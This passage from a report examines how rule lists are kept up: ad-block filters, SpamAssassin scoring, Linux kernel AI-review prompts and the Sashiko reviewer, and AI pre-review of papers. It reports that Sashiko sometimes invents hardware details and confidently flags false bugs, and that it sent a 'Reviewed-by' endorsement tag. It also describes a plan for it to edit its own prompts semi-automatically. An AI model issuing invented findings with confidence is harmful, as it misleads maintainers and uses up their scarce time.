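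A new address does not prove intent to evade, and nearly a third of the domain changes were moves from one Google domain to another. Blocking generally did not fall back to its earlier level after a new rule, so the study found no overall trend of successful evasion. However, EasyList's maintainers accuse some advertising companies of watching the list's public changes and switching domains in response.

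Research since then has concentrated on gaps in coverage. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, still relies on the 2018 crawl for its statement that roughly 90% of the rules never trigger. *From Third-Party to First-Party* (2026) tested EasyList and its sister list EasyPrivacy on tracking requests that go to the visited website's own domain instead of an outside company's. The two lists flagged none of them, although rules could have caught many. The researchers derived 181 new rules from patterns in the addresses, and these caught 63% of the tracking requests and wrongly matched 3% of the others.

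EasyPrivacy did much better against a version of Google Analytics that sends data through a server the website controls. *SST-Guard* (2026) found that the list blocked 93.5% of the requests. Most of that success depended on a few rules that match the default address rather than the tracking itself. This is ordinary brittleness, and the list blocked nothing on 166 domains with customised settings. The maintainers added rules after the researchers reported the gaps.

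### Why volunteer lists grow

When an ad gets through, someone has a reason to ask for a rule, and the maintainer who adds it can see the ad disappear. Nobody complains about an unused rule or notices the improvement when a maintainer deletes one, but users do complain if the deletion brings an ad back. Deleting a rule also takes more research than adding one, because the maintainer has to find out why the rule exists and which sites might still depend on it.

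Repairs can also make a list longer. Alrizah and colleagues found 869 cases in which editors fixed wrongly blocked content by adding an exception. An exception is often the safest fix because the original rule may work well everywhere else, but it leaves editors with two rules to maintain.

The best measurements of this pattern come from Sigma, a public collection of rules for spotting cyberattacks in computer logs. Contributors add exclusions to stop a rule from flagging harmless activity. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U (2026) found 1,642 changes that added exclusions over nine years and 304 that removed them. They estimated that 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. They write that "Adding is somebody's task at the moment the noise appears", while nobody has the task of removing exclusions.

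An exclusion also suppresses the alerts that might have led someone to reconsider it. Exclusions lasted just as long on rules that were the collection's only defence against a particular attack technique as on other rules, so maintainers do not seem to have reviewed the riskiest ones first. An instruction telling an AI reviewer to ignore some kind of finding could persist in the same way.

Some projects make old rules easier to check. uBlock Origin's *CONTRIBUTING.md*, the guide for contributors to another ad blocker's filters, requires every new filter to cite the report that prompted it. The report partly serves as a cornerstone case. Contributors add new filters at the end of the file and move old ones there after confirming that they are still necessary. The filters most likely to be obsolete therefore collect at the top, but someone still has to check them.

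AdGuard, which makes ad-blocking software, has a stricter policy for its registry of blocklists. According to *What Blocklists Can Be Added Here*, it removes any list that has gone a year without support. This policy does not address dead rules in lists that are still active.

### How SpamAssassin scores a message

A single EasyList rule can block a request, whereas most SpamAssassin rules supply only a little evidence. SpamAssassin adds the scores of all the rules that match a message and marks it as spam if the total reaches a threshold, 5.0 by default. Rules that recognize signs of legitimate mail can subtract points.

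Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* includes an old example of a spam message that got through:

| What the rules detected | Score |
|---|---|
| "!!!" in the subject line | 0.650 |
| HTML with no plain-text version | 0.320 |
| Two kinds of unusual font colour | 0.200 |
| HTML in the message | 0.100 |
| An undecided result from the learning filter | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.271 |

The message was far below the threshold, and doubling the score for exclamation marks would raise its total only to 1.921. An administrator would need other evidence to catch it. The scoring also limits the damage from a bad rule. If a friend writes "!!!" in a subject line, the message gains 0.65 points and still arrives.

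MYCIN also added up weak evidence, but physicians supplied its numbers. SpamAssassin derives many of its scores from real mail. This helps when two rules detect the same trick, because a program that sets all the scores together can lower the scores of overlapping rules if their combined weight causes errors. MYCIN's arithmetic did not account for this kind of overlap.

### Testing rules on volunteers' mail

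Spam changes quickly. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, the developers separated rule updates from software releases because rules were becoming less effective before users received them. The developers then needed a fast way to find out which rules worked.

A SpamAssassin developer first puts a new rule in a personal "sandbox". Volunteers keep collections of their own mail, sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Apache SpamAssassin's *Nightly Mass-Check Runs* describes how a script on each volunteer's computer downloads the latest rules, runs them over that mail and uploads a log. The log has one line per message, listing the rules that matched. The messages never leave the volunteer's computer.

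The project's server combines the logs and calculates each rule's accuracy. One measure, S/O, compares how often the rule matches spam with how often it matches any mail, giving the two kinds equal weight:

```
S/O = % of spam matched / (% of spam matched + % of legitimate mail matched)
```

To qualify for distribution, a spam rule should have an S/O of at least 0.95, match more than 0.25% of spam and match less than 1% of legitimate mail. The *Rules Project* page on promotion gives these as ball-park figures. *RFE* (Mason, 2006), a request to change the software, sets a much lower minimum of 0.02% for spam matched.

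Suppose a rule matches a phrase that appears in 2% of spam and 0.05% of legitimate mail. Its S/O is 2 / 2.05, or about 0.98, so it qualifies. If spammers mostly abandon the phrase and it falls to 0.1% of spam, the S/O drops to 0.1 / 0.15, or about 0.67. The rule no longer qualifies, even though its text and its effect on legitimate mail have not changed.

Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes a nightly script that uses the previous day's figures to choose which rules to distribute. A separate job sets the scores. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check*, the developers set the scores for version 3.2.0 with a genetic algorithm, which tries many combinations and builds on the better ones. The Apache SpamAssassin (2020) server notes list a program of the same kind in the nightly job.

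### What makes a rule leave

An EasyList rule stays until someone removes it, but a SpamAssassin rule under nightly testing drops out of the next update if it stops qualifying. The SpamAssassin developers therefore do not have to wait for a complaint or take the blame for deleting it. The rule remains in the sandbox and can return if the spam it catches reappears.

According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Life Cycle*, core rules that ship with the program are exempt from the criteria, and developers have to delete them by hand if they do badly for "an extended period of time". Rules that consult outside network services, rely on users' settings or learn from mail are always eligible for distribution. Part of SpamAssassin therefore has the same weakness as EasyList.

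EasyList could not easily copy the nightly test. Many of its rules cover a single website and would fail any minimum for frequency. Email users can also sort their own mail fairly easily, but someone has to look at a web page to tell whether a rule has broken it. Researchers therefore had to inspect pages visually when they derived the 181 tracking rules.

Review rules are also hard to judge by how often they are used. OpenAI's rule about `rawResponseItem` might go unused for a year and still prevent a serious mistake. It is fairer to retire a rule because its findings are inaccurate, and maintainers can test rarely used rules by planting errors. A strong model may also catch a problem without the rule, but establishing this requires a controlled comparison.

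The same privacy arrangement would work well for AI code review. Companies that share review guidance could test a proposed instruction on their own past code changes and publish only how often it led to correct and incorrect findings. Each test would cost more than testing a spam rule, because it needs a language model and probably several runs.

### When the testers run short

The test's accuracy depends on the mail it uses. *Adjusting Rule Scores* advises medical organizations to lower the scores of rules about drugs, and mortgage brokers to lower those about debt, because their legitimate mail contains words that usually suggest spam. Volunteers who run a script every night probably don't receive a typical mix of mail either. The project encourages people to take part by advertising better accuracy on their own email.

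Old results are another risk. Hardin explains in *Masscheck Rescore Failure Analysis and Proposed Fix* that the scoring job accepts ordinary logs up to two days old and logs from tests that use network services up to seven days old. These limits apply only to the age of the logs, so a fresh log can still describe old messages.

The process also stops if too few people take part, because scoring normally needs at least ten contributors. A "force" setting lowers this minimum to eight and reduces the number of messages required. According to the server notes, the setting should be removed once the project has more than ten reliable contributors. The nightly job was running with it in April 2026, when it failed because the network tests had supplied only 66,682 of the 100,000 legitimate messages needed.

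Hardin attributed the shortage to a scheduling problem that seems to have affected a single contributor. The job ran the network scoring first and quit when that failed, so it never tried the non-network scoring. No rule update went out, which also held back corrections to faulty rules. Users kept the last published version, which is safer than distributing badly tested scores but gives spammers more time. Hardin expected the system to recover within a week and proposed reusing the previous scores for whichever part failed so the rest could continue.

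The wider project has shrunk slightly. An Apache SpamAssassin board report written after November 2024 listed 33 people with permission to change the code and 15 on the management committee. A later report, written after August 2025, listed 32 and 13, and nobody new had gained permission to change the code since March 2024. These figures do not measure how many volunteers test rules, and the later report described submissions for rule testing as "continuing smoothly". Even so, a single scheduling problem stopped the updates in April 2026.

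## The Linux kernel's review prompts

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have produced the fullest public record so far of experts writing guidance for an AI reviewer. They send proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where they also argue about the AI reviewer. Each subsystem, or part of the kernel, has maintainers who decide which patches to accept. To review a patch well, a person or a model often needs to know rules that apply throughout a subsystem but appear in no manual, such as which lock a function expects its caller to hold.

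The people who know these rules have little time. Gushchin and Brewer (2026) argue in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* that code review, not code writing, has always limited the speed of large open-source projects. An AI reviewer could do some of that work for maintainers, or add to it if they have to keep disproving its false claims.

### How Mason's prompts grew

Chris Mason, a kernel developer, began writing review prompts for Anthropic's Claude in 2025, and other developers found that the prompts also worked with Google's Gemini models. The *review prompts* repository contains protocol files that tell the model how to conduct a review, descriptions of common kinds of bug, and guides to individual subsystems. It also has a skill that loads automatically when a developer works in a copy of the kernel's source code. According to NIPA AIR's *Running AI Reviews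 Locally*, the automatic reviews of networking patches use Mason's prompts.

Some of the improvements came from mistakes in the AI reviews. For BPF, the subsystem that lets users run small programs safely inside the kernel, Mason read developers' replies to the reviews and adjusted the prompts by hand. Pathologists extended their ripple-down rules in much the same way, by correcting wrong conclusions on real cases. Roman Gushchin (2026), a Google engineer who built on the prompts, praised this work in a message to the kernel list and said that developers now had to repeat it for all the other subsystems.

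In January 2026 Mason split the review into separate tasks and explained why in *AI review prompt updates* (Mason, 2026). A script divides a large patch into chunks and extracts the changed functions, so the model doesn't have to find them or keep the whole patch in context at every step. But each task has its own context window, so the model may have to repeat research it did for another chunk. Mason reported that the new setup caught more bugs and often used fewer tokens. He gave no figures, but left the old prompts in place so others could compare the two.

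The old prompts told the model to look for bugs in a patch but did not tell it to check whether the patch's premise was right. Under one of the new tasks, if a patch is described as fixing a bug reported by syzkaller, an automated testing tool, the model has to check that the bug exists.

### Sashiko's eleven stages

In March 2026 Gushchin announced an AI reviewer called Sashiko in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026). It reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several others. Google pays for the model, and the Linux Foundation owns the code. Gushchin had first tried Mason's prompts with few changes but found it hard to keep the system stable. Sashiko therefore combines the subsystem guides with its own review procedure, which has eleven stages according to the documentation for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*.

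| Stage | What the model does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Looks at the patch's purpose and design, and at whether it breaks programs that rely on the kernel |
| 2 | Checks that the code does what the patch's description claims |
| 3 | Follows the order in which the code runs, including what happens after an error |
| 4 | Looks for memory that the code never releases, or uses after releasing it |
| 5 | Looks for errors in locking and between pieces of code that run at the same time |
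| 6 | Looks for security flaws |
| 7 | Checks how drivers use the hardware |
| 8 | Merges duplicate and overlapping concerns from stages 1 to 7 |
| 9 | Compares these with concerns it considered but dismissed, and keeps those that survive a check against the code |
| 10 | Verifies the remaining concerns, removes false positives and estimates severity |
| 11 | Writes a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines |

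Suppose a patch adds the last two lines of this invented example:

```
  buf = kzalloc(size, GFP_KERNEL);
  if (!buf)
          return -ENOMEM;
+ if (size > dev->max_size)
+         return -EINVAL;
```

The first line reserves some memory. The new lines return an error if the requested size is too large, but they don't release the memory first, so the kernel loses it every time this happens. In stage 3 the model might notice that the new error path skips the clean-up, and in stage 4 it might report a memory leak. Stage 8 merges the two findings. If the model had also dismissed the leak, perhaps by assuming that the calling function would release the memory, it rereads the code in stage 9 to decide whether the leak is real. The model then rates the bug and writes the email.

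If this code started up a driver and its first line called `devm_kzalloc` instead, the kernel would free the memory automatically when the driver failed to start. The early return would then be harmless, and a leak report would be a false positive. A strong model very probably knows this. The subsystem guides are most useful for similar facts that are harder to find.

In an earlier release, the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.1.6*, a single stage did the work now split among stages 8, 9 and 10. The developers left the seven bug searches unchanged and added stages to sort and check the results, which suggests that wrong findings had become the more pressing problem.

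### Separating facts from instructions

Mason's original prompts mixed facts about the kernel with instructions for the model. An explanation of what `devm_kzalloc` does is equally useful to a person, to Claude and to Gemini, while an instruction such as "Use the search tool to find every caller before you report a leak" makes sense only for a model that has such a tool and tends to report leaks too early.

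Gushchin wanted to separate them because the mixture was hard to share. Mason and Gushchin used different models and tools, could barely test each other's set-ups and found the results fragile. Gushchin proposed that the subsystem guides contain no commands and nothing specific to a model or tool, so that every AI reviewer could use them. General advice, such as how to judge a bug's severity, could also be shared. Each tool would still have its own review procedure, because a service that reviews patches in bulk needs to be stable and economical, while a developer checking unfinished work might prefer a conversation with the model.

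Mason was moving in the same direction, partly to make the prompts easier to maintain. In a January message, Mason (2026) reported that he had removed most of the procedure from the prompts to concentrate on how the kernel works. He expected that the guides would otherwise fill up over time with conditions about which kernel version each statement applied to. Theodore Tso, another kernel developer, had suggested keeping the guides with the kernel's source code, so that each kernel version would include the facts that applied to it.

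Expert systems already separated rules from the engine, and XCON kept its component data apart from its rules. The kernel developers have another reason to do this, because they change the engine far more often. An instruction that compensates for one model's weakness may be useless or harmful with the next model, while a fact about locking stays true until someone changes the locking code. Keeping the two in separate files lets developers switch models without calling the facts into question.

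The split also makes it easier to find the right maintainer. A specialist in memory management can check a statement about memory without knowing how Sashiko works. Gushchin thought these guides could be short, since explaining a few high-level concepts that are hard to grasp from the code could help a lot, while long documentation might be counterproductive.

### The test on 1,000 old bugs

When kernel developers fix a bug, they usually add a "Fixes:" line naming the change that introduced it, so there are many past patches with known bugs. Gushchin tested Sashiko, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 recent, unfiltered cases, and it found 53% of the bugs. The announcement, much of which Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) quotes in a reply, also says the figure had been in the low 30s a couple of months earlier.

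Gushchin attributed the rise to better models, a better review procedure and better subsystem guides. He later estimated that the multi-stage procedure had improved the discovery rate by almost 10%, without saying whether he meant percentage points. He gave no separate figure for the guides, so this test doesn't show how much they contributed. Measuring that would require a run with the same model and procedure but no guides.

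The benchmark tool that comes with Sashiko uses another model as a judge, which compares the findings with a description of the real bug and marks each bug as detected, partially detected or missed. This makes it practical to run a thousand cases, but the score depends on how leniently the judge marks.

The test could include only bugs that human reviewers had missed, so people would score zero on it however many other bugs they had caught. Sashiko's documentation says that the result is "in some sense" already above human level because people missed all of these bugs, but the result doesn't show whether Sashiko is better than human reviewers overall. It shows that Sashiko can find many bugs that people miss, which is probably more useful to a maintainer than a tool that repeats what a colleague would have said. Gushchin also noted that a perfect score was arguably out of reach, because some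 build failures and performance problems are very hard or impossible to see by reading the code.

The test also doesn't measure false positives, so a reviewer that flagged everything could find most of the bugs and still be unbearable to work with.

### Disagreement about false positives

Gushchin said the project desperately needed a better test for false positives, ideally on a set of patches that experts had agreed were correct. Stoakes, who helps maintain the memory-management subsystem, doubted that any kernel patches, including his own, were perfect. Without such a test, people have relied on their own experience.

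The dispute sharpened in March, when Andrew Morton, the lead maintainer of memory management, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Stoakes and other sub-maintainers objected. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) gives the figures that the two sides used. A separate argument broke out in May in Krzysztof Kozlowski's (2026) thread *Stop false review statements*. Guenter Roeck, another maintainer, disagreed with him.

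| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko's documentation | False positives "well within 20% range", most of them debatable | A limited number of manual checks |
| Morton | About 60% hit rate | Whole reviews, not individual comments |
| Stoakes | About half noise | One set of his own patches |
| Kozlowski | 80–90% false positives | A rough impression |
| Roeck | 80–90% true positives | A rough impression |

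Stoakes objected that Morton's figure counted reviews, and that the rate for individual comments was worse. An author who has to answer every comment needs the rate per comment. The 204 reviews with findings that Exelbierd analysed contained 466 findings, or about 2.3 each, so ten such reviews would contain about 23. If six of the ten reviews identified a real bug, as few as six of the 23 findings might be correct (26%). If the only mistakes were a single finding in each of the other four reviews, 19 would be correct (83%). Morton's figure is therefore compatible with almost any opinion of Sashiko in the table.

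Kozlowski and Roeck could both be right about their own patches, since Gushchin acknowledged that some subsystems had good guides and others did not. They may also have counted false positives differently, because a comment can be true but too trivial to bother with. Exelbierd later tried to compare Sashiko's false positives with those of human reviewers, and wrote in a follow-up post that the interesting part was defining a false positive (Exelbierd, 2026).

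### What a wrong finding costs

In *Citation Needed*, a proposal for a conference talk, Fuad Tabba (2026) writes that on a difficult subsystem, Sashiko sometimes invents a detail of the processor's design and confidently reports a bug based on it. Marc Zyngier, a maintainer of the code that runs virtual machines on Arm processors, found it especially annoying when an AI agent got "creative about specifications", because the report was close enough to the truth that a maintainer had to spend time disproving it.

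MYCIN could not do this because it could not add facts to its rule base. Tabba explains the inventions as the model guessing where its guidance lacks detail. He thinks a better model would guess less, but the guidance is the part maintainers can fix themselves. He also thinks a finding of this kind does more harm than a missed bug, and that enough of them will lead people to ignore the tool.

Kozlowski had already stopped reading Sashiko's reviews, much as clinicians with alert fatigue dismiss warnings unread, and had sent a patch to stop the emails. But his main complaint was about responsibility. Sashiko had sent out a "Reviewed-by" tag, which in kernel practice is a person's signed opinion that a patch is fit to include. Kozlowski argued that a tool cannot hold an opinion or make such a statement. Roeck answered that no policy forbade the tag, and that after several weeks he trusted Sashiko's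 reviews significantly more than human ones.

Laurent Pinchart, a third maintainer, argued in the same thread that maintainers put up with poor comments from inexperienced human reviewers because those reviewers learn from the replies. An AI reviewer, he said, produces comments on a much larger scale and does not learn from the conversation. He strongly opposed forcing authors to act on its reviews.

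Mason's work on BPF partly answers Pinchart, since the reviewer did improve when somebody read the replies and rewrote the prompts. But this work falls to people who have little time for it. Stoakes was willing to give feedback if it took little effort, but Gushchin had no way for him to mark which comments were useful, and worried that building one would mean building a whole issue-tracking system. Gushchin hoped instead to have Sashiko read the email replies and perhaps adjust its own prompts semi-automatically. That would save work, but unless someone checked the changes, a maintainer's mistaken reply could put a false statement into a guide.

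Gushchin's more immediate answer to the complaints was to control who received the reviews. He considered sending only reports of serious bugs, or sending everything to the author and copying maintainers only when the problem was severe. He also promised to send no public emails unless a subsystem's maintainers agreed. For memory management, he suggested starting with the author and a list of volunteers. These measures reduce the burden and let each subsystem decide how much noise it will accept, but they don't make the findings more accurate.

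Theodore Tso (2026) defended Sashiko by comparing it with an older automatic tester that Intel runs in its own data centre. That tool was closed source and sent its reports to the public list, but hardly anyone complained because the reports were useful and the noise was low. The comparison supports his case only where Sashiko's noise is also low, and the maintainers disagreed about whether it was. The developers of ext4, a widely used file system, decided to accept Sashiko on this basis.

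Another remedy is to compare several models. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, had secured a budget for Meta's models by August and was running several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings. Two models are unlikely to invent the same detail independently, but if both use the same incorrect guide, they may well produce the same false report.

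### Comments on bugs that the author did not write

A correct finding can also be unwelcome, because Sashiko reads the code around a patch and may report an old bug to someone who only changed a nearby line. To measure how often this happened, Exelbierd collected data on 406 patch sets from the memory-management list and a sample of 500 from the main kernel list, as of 1 April 2026. A program searched the memory-management reviews for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch" and used them to sort the findings.

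| What the finding was about | Share of findings | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted patch | 72% | 74 words |
| How the patch interacts with existing code | 12% | 103 words |
| A bug that was already there | 9% | 62 words |
| Unclassified | 8% | 47 words |

About 81% of reviews mentioned no old bugs. In the other 19%, old bugs took up 28% of the text on average, or about 19 extra lines, and a few reviews consisted mostly of them. Morton could therefore reasonably think of the typical review as being about the patch, while Stoakes worried about the authors who received the exceptions.

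Exelbierd had also suspected that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs to different authors, but found almost no evidence of this. Across 16 subsystems, the program identified only one pair of closely similar findings, both on similar patches by the same person.

The 9% figure is probably too low. A reader of *Exelbierd* (2026), LWN's news item about the study, pointed out that the program could recognize an old bug only if Sashiko had described it as old, and gave an example of a review entirely about existing problems that the program would not have counted. Exelbierd replied that he had avoided using a language model to classify the findings because he would have had to check its work. He also did not try to judge whether any finding was correct.

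Other AI reviewers have the same tendency. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code team described one that spent most of its effort on existing code. The kernel developer Paul McKenney commented on LWN that old bugs still need fixing, but not necessarily by the person who submitted the patch, especially if that person is a newcomer. An AI reviewer could send such findings to the subsystem's maintainers instead, although this would add to the workload that Stoakes was worried about.

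### AI-written guides and their owners

Mason has always wanted each subsystem's maintainers to own its guide. By January, the maintainers of the network file system NFS and of the scheduler, which decides what the processor runs next, had contributed theirs. Others had reviewed the details on BPF and block storage. If a subsystem's maintainers weren't interested, Mason planned to limit its guide to obviously correct details or not to run reviews on its patches.

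In April, Mason told the list that most of the guides were "mostly AI generated", according to a later message in the thread (Mason, 2026). Stoakes had not known this. Mason had linked to one of the memory-management guides, and Stoakes complained cheerfully that it made him want to start editing. Mason replied that this was the intention and that he was hoping for help with all six.

This largely avoids the work that took up so much of a knowledge engineer's time. A model can read the code and draft a guide in minutes, and the expert then corrects the draft, which suits experts better than being asked for general rules. The risk is now that the expert will miss errors in the draft. Expert systems usually lacked a rule because nobody had thought of it, whereas a model fills such a gap with a plausible sentence that may be wrong, and a busy expert may leave it in. Stoakes had warned in January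 that documentation with subtle errors was worse than none and suggested that a maintainer with the right expertise should formally approve anything of this kind, and Mason agreed.

Sean Christopherson (2026), who maintains KVM, the kernel's virtual-machine code, wanted to put the facts into the kernel's own documentation. A colleague had pointed out that the guides would also be useful to people, and Christopherson thought it would be a shame if some of the kernel's best documentation ended up buried in prompts. Experts already review changes to the documentation and could update it in the same patch as the code, without watching a separate repository. Christopherson had also long wanted a proper description of KVM's more difficult internals, and did not mind if AI review was the motivation for writing it.

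More people would read a guide under his proposal, so someone would be more likely to notice an error. A programmer who relies on a false statement about locking will eventually discover that it is wrong. If only a model reads the file, the error can remain for as long as the false findings it causes seem believable.

Copyright is an obstacle. In an exchange that Mason quotes, Tso warned that the legal status of AI-written text was unclear. This matters little for a review but more for text that developers paste into the kernel's documentation. When Stoakes learned how the guides had come about, he conceded that Tso had a point. An expert who rewrites a draft thoroughly would reduce the legal uncertainty and the risk of error, but the rewriting would take up much of the time the draft had saved.

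### A citation and a real patch for every rule

Tabba wrote and maintains the guides for KVM and the arm64 processor family. He says that they catch real bugs in live reviews, but that one statement in them was wrong from the start and another became wrong when somebody changed the code, a simple case of maintenance decay. He gives no count of either kind of error.

His proposal to the Linux Plumbers Conference, which took place in Prague in October 2026, was to treat review guidance the way the kernel treats code. Each subsystem's guidance would have an owner of record in MAINTAINERS, the file that lists who is responsible for each part of the kernel. This need not be the person who maintains the code. The owner would cite a specification or the source code for each claim, and pin each rule to a real patch with a known verdict. An entry for the earlier example might look like this:

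```
FACT      Memory from devm_kzalloc belongs to the device. The kernel
          releases it if the driver fails to start, or on detaching.
SOURCE    drivers/base/devres.c
PATCH     a past change that returns early after devm_kzalloc
VERDICT   no leak
```

The citation helps with both of Tabba's failures. Anyone who doubts a statement can check its source, and an author who has to find a source may discover that the statement was never true. The citation also makes decay easier to detect, because a simple script could list every claim whose cited file had changed since the owner last checked it. Many of those changes would be irrelevant, so the owner would still have to read them.

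The pinned patch is a cornerstone case, which the owner can rerun after each edit to the guide. Like a test patient with the old amiodarone code, it can go out of date along with the rule. If developers changed how the kernel releases this memory, the test would still pass, because the verdict would still be right for the old code. The owner needs the citations to know when to replace the patch.

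Neither measure guarantees a correct review. Tabba says there is no mechanical check that a model with correct guidance will reach the right verdict, and he brought this to the conference as an open problem. A pinned patch tests the model on only one case, and Sashiko may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next, according to its documentation. A maintainer would therefore have to decide what success rate over several runs is acceptable before trusting the rule.

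The proposal also leaves out the rules that are hardest to tie to a patch with a known verdict. A verdict is known only where somebody has already found the bug or argued the case, so a rule about a mistake nobody has made yet would need an artificial patch.

### What the maintainers have decided

Earlier in 2026, developers at LSFMM, an annual meeting on storage, file systems and memory management, supported moving the guides into the kernel's source. According to Tabba, they didn't settle what standard the guides would have to meet or who would be responsible for them. He wanted the Plumbers session to decide whether the guidance should enter the source as code, with an owner and tests, or stay where it was. He offered to go first with KVM on arm64. No decision appears to have been publicly recorded since then, so having an owner of record is still only a proposal.

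The maintainers did decide that month that developers no longer have to say when they have used a language model to write a patch, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, had firmly backed AI tools in July, as the critic DeVault (2026) describes in *AI in Linux*. In *Boro*, another proposal for the conference, Righi (2026) writes that Sashiko had become the "de facto standard" for reviewing patches on the mailing lists. Use of the AI reviewer has therefore spread faster than agreement on who looks after its guidance.

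It also depends on donated computing. Corbet (2026), in *Development tools*, warned that Google would probably stop donating it at some point, and hoped that developers would still be able to review patches themselves when that happened. Separating facts from instructions gives some protection, since the guides would remain useful with another company's model or without a model.

Finding owners may be harder. Writing about a related plan for formal descriptions of the kernel's functions, Corbet noted that almost everyone likes precise specifications but few people will write and maintain them without being paid. In November a memory-management reviewer stepped down over the time lost to poor AI-written patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. The same small group of reviewers would have to check the six memory-management guides.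 For subsystems that cannot spare anyone, the most practical policy is still Mason's fallback from January, which is to keep only obviously correct statements or leave the AI reviewer off.

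## Skills and checklists for reviewing scientific papers

Scientific peer review, like kernel review, depends on unpaid expert time, but some of its written rules had owners and dated versions long before anyone gave them to a language model. Conferences write scoring rubrics for their reviewers, and medical researchers maintain checklists of what a paper should report. An AI reviewer can follow many of these rules well, but it does worse where a good review depends on knowing what researchers in a particular field consider normal or important.

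### The BOSC 2026 pre-reviewer

The Bioinformatics Open Source Conference (BOSC) is a volunteer-run meeting about open software and data for biology. In most years it receives 60 to 100 abstracts, and three people review each one using a public rubric. *AI-assisted pre-review of open-source software submissions* (Ohta, Harris and Carbon, 2026) describes how the organisers wrote a skill for Claude Code that checked submissions before the human reviewers saw them.

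The agent opened the project link the author had given and inspected the files, licence, change history and number of contributors. It then gave each criterion a score and a one-line explanation. A companion tool, Runabilly, had Claude try to build the software within an hour in a disposable, isolated environment.

| Criterion | What the agent checked | Result for 60 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Whether the address leads to the project's source | 39 available, 3 unreachable or nonexistent |
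| Open | Whether the project has a recognized open licence that matches the author's declaration | 37 matched, 3 had no usable licence |
| Fresh | Whether the project had appeared at BOSC in the past four years | 50 new, 10 seen before |
| Active | Whether several people maintain the project | 20 in the top tier, 16 short-lived or with one contributor |
| Runnable | Whether the software builds and passes its own tests | 17 passed, 18 warnings, 5 failures, 4 with nothing to build, 16 not attempted |
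| Human-generated | Whether an AI agent seems to have written most of the project | 45 looked human, 11 showed some AI help, 4 looked mostly AI-written |

A warning meant that the code looked healthy but needed something the test environment lacked, such as a graphics processor or a commercial licence. Only one of the five failures came from a fault in the code. The others were two dead links and two projects not packaged as buildable software. The label "failure" could therefore mislead a reviewer who did not read the explanation. The last criterion was experimental, and BOSC did not penalize anyone for using AI.

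The organisers already had a detailed rubric, so they needed much less elicitation than the builders of an expert system. They still found gaps in it when they ran the skill on abstracts from past conferences and compared its scores with the human reviews. The agent missed one project that had returned under a new name because it compared only titles, so the organisers changed the "Fresh" criterion to compare authors and full texts. Another address led to a huge shared repository, which the agent marked as available even though nobody could have identified the project inside it. The "Available" criterion now requires the agent to confirm that the repository matches the project.

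The rubric's "Active" criterion needed two changes because it had no suitable tier for a project that several people built in a short burst and then left alone, and it did not count work elsewhere in the same organisation. Disagreements over real submissions revealed both omissions, much as wrong conclusions prompted new ripple-down rules. The old abstracts could also serve as cornerstone cases if the organisers rerun them after every later change.

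Testing on old abstracts did not reveal every gap. In 2026 some authors declared an open licence on the submission form, but their repository had no licence file or a different licence. The agent gave these projects a failing score, although the organisers had intended a medium one. Ohta and colleagues blame the rubric's imprecision. This fits the cases with no licence file, because the published rubric lists a missing licence file under "medium" and "no license" under "failing", and both descriptions apply. It fits the mismatched licences less well, because the rubric clearly puts a valid licence that does not match the declaration in the medium tier. In those cases the model may have misapplied the rule.

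Ohta and colleagues give no rate of agreement between the AI and human scores, for either the old abstracts or the new ones. The evidence from 2026 is a survey that 17 of the 28 reviewers answered, including one of the paper's authors. All 15 who had used the results found them at least somewhat helpful. Ten estimated that the pre-review saved them at least three minutes per abstract. Nine always double-checked it and six sometimes did, but only two noticed an error, and both errors were minor. Reviewers most often named availability and licensing as useful, and both are easy to verify.

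For next year, the organisers want to remove ambiguity from the criteria and evaluate models they could run on their own computers, so that they don't have to send submissions to an outside company. They will probably extend the skill to more of the rubric. Eleven of the reviewers wanted help judging novelty, and nine wanted help judging relevance to the conference. One objected that AI advice on relevance would bias reviewers even if they were free to ignore it, and that people who can take responsibility for such judgements should make them.

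### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied the harder task of reviewing a whole paper. They chose 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*, whose original peer reviews the journals had released. Three AI reviewers, running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, reviewed the manuscripts as they stood before peer review. The models could read the supplementary files and code and search the web, except the publishers' sites.

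The researchers divided the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Forty-five scientists, each working on papers from their own subfield, spent 469 hours judging them. They decided whether each criticism was correct and rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2. If a correct criticism had at least some significance, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Finally, they picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

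| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | Passed all three at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human by a statistically significant margin, and the other two models scored about the same as that human.

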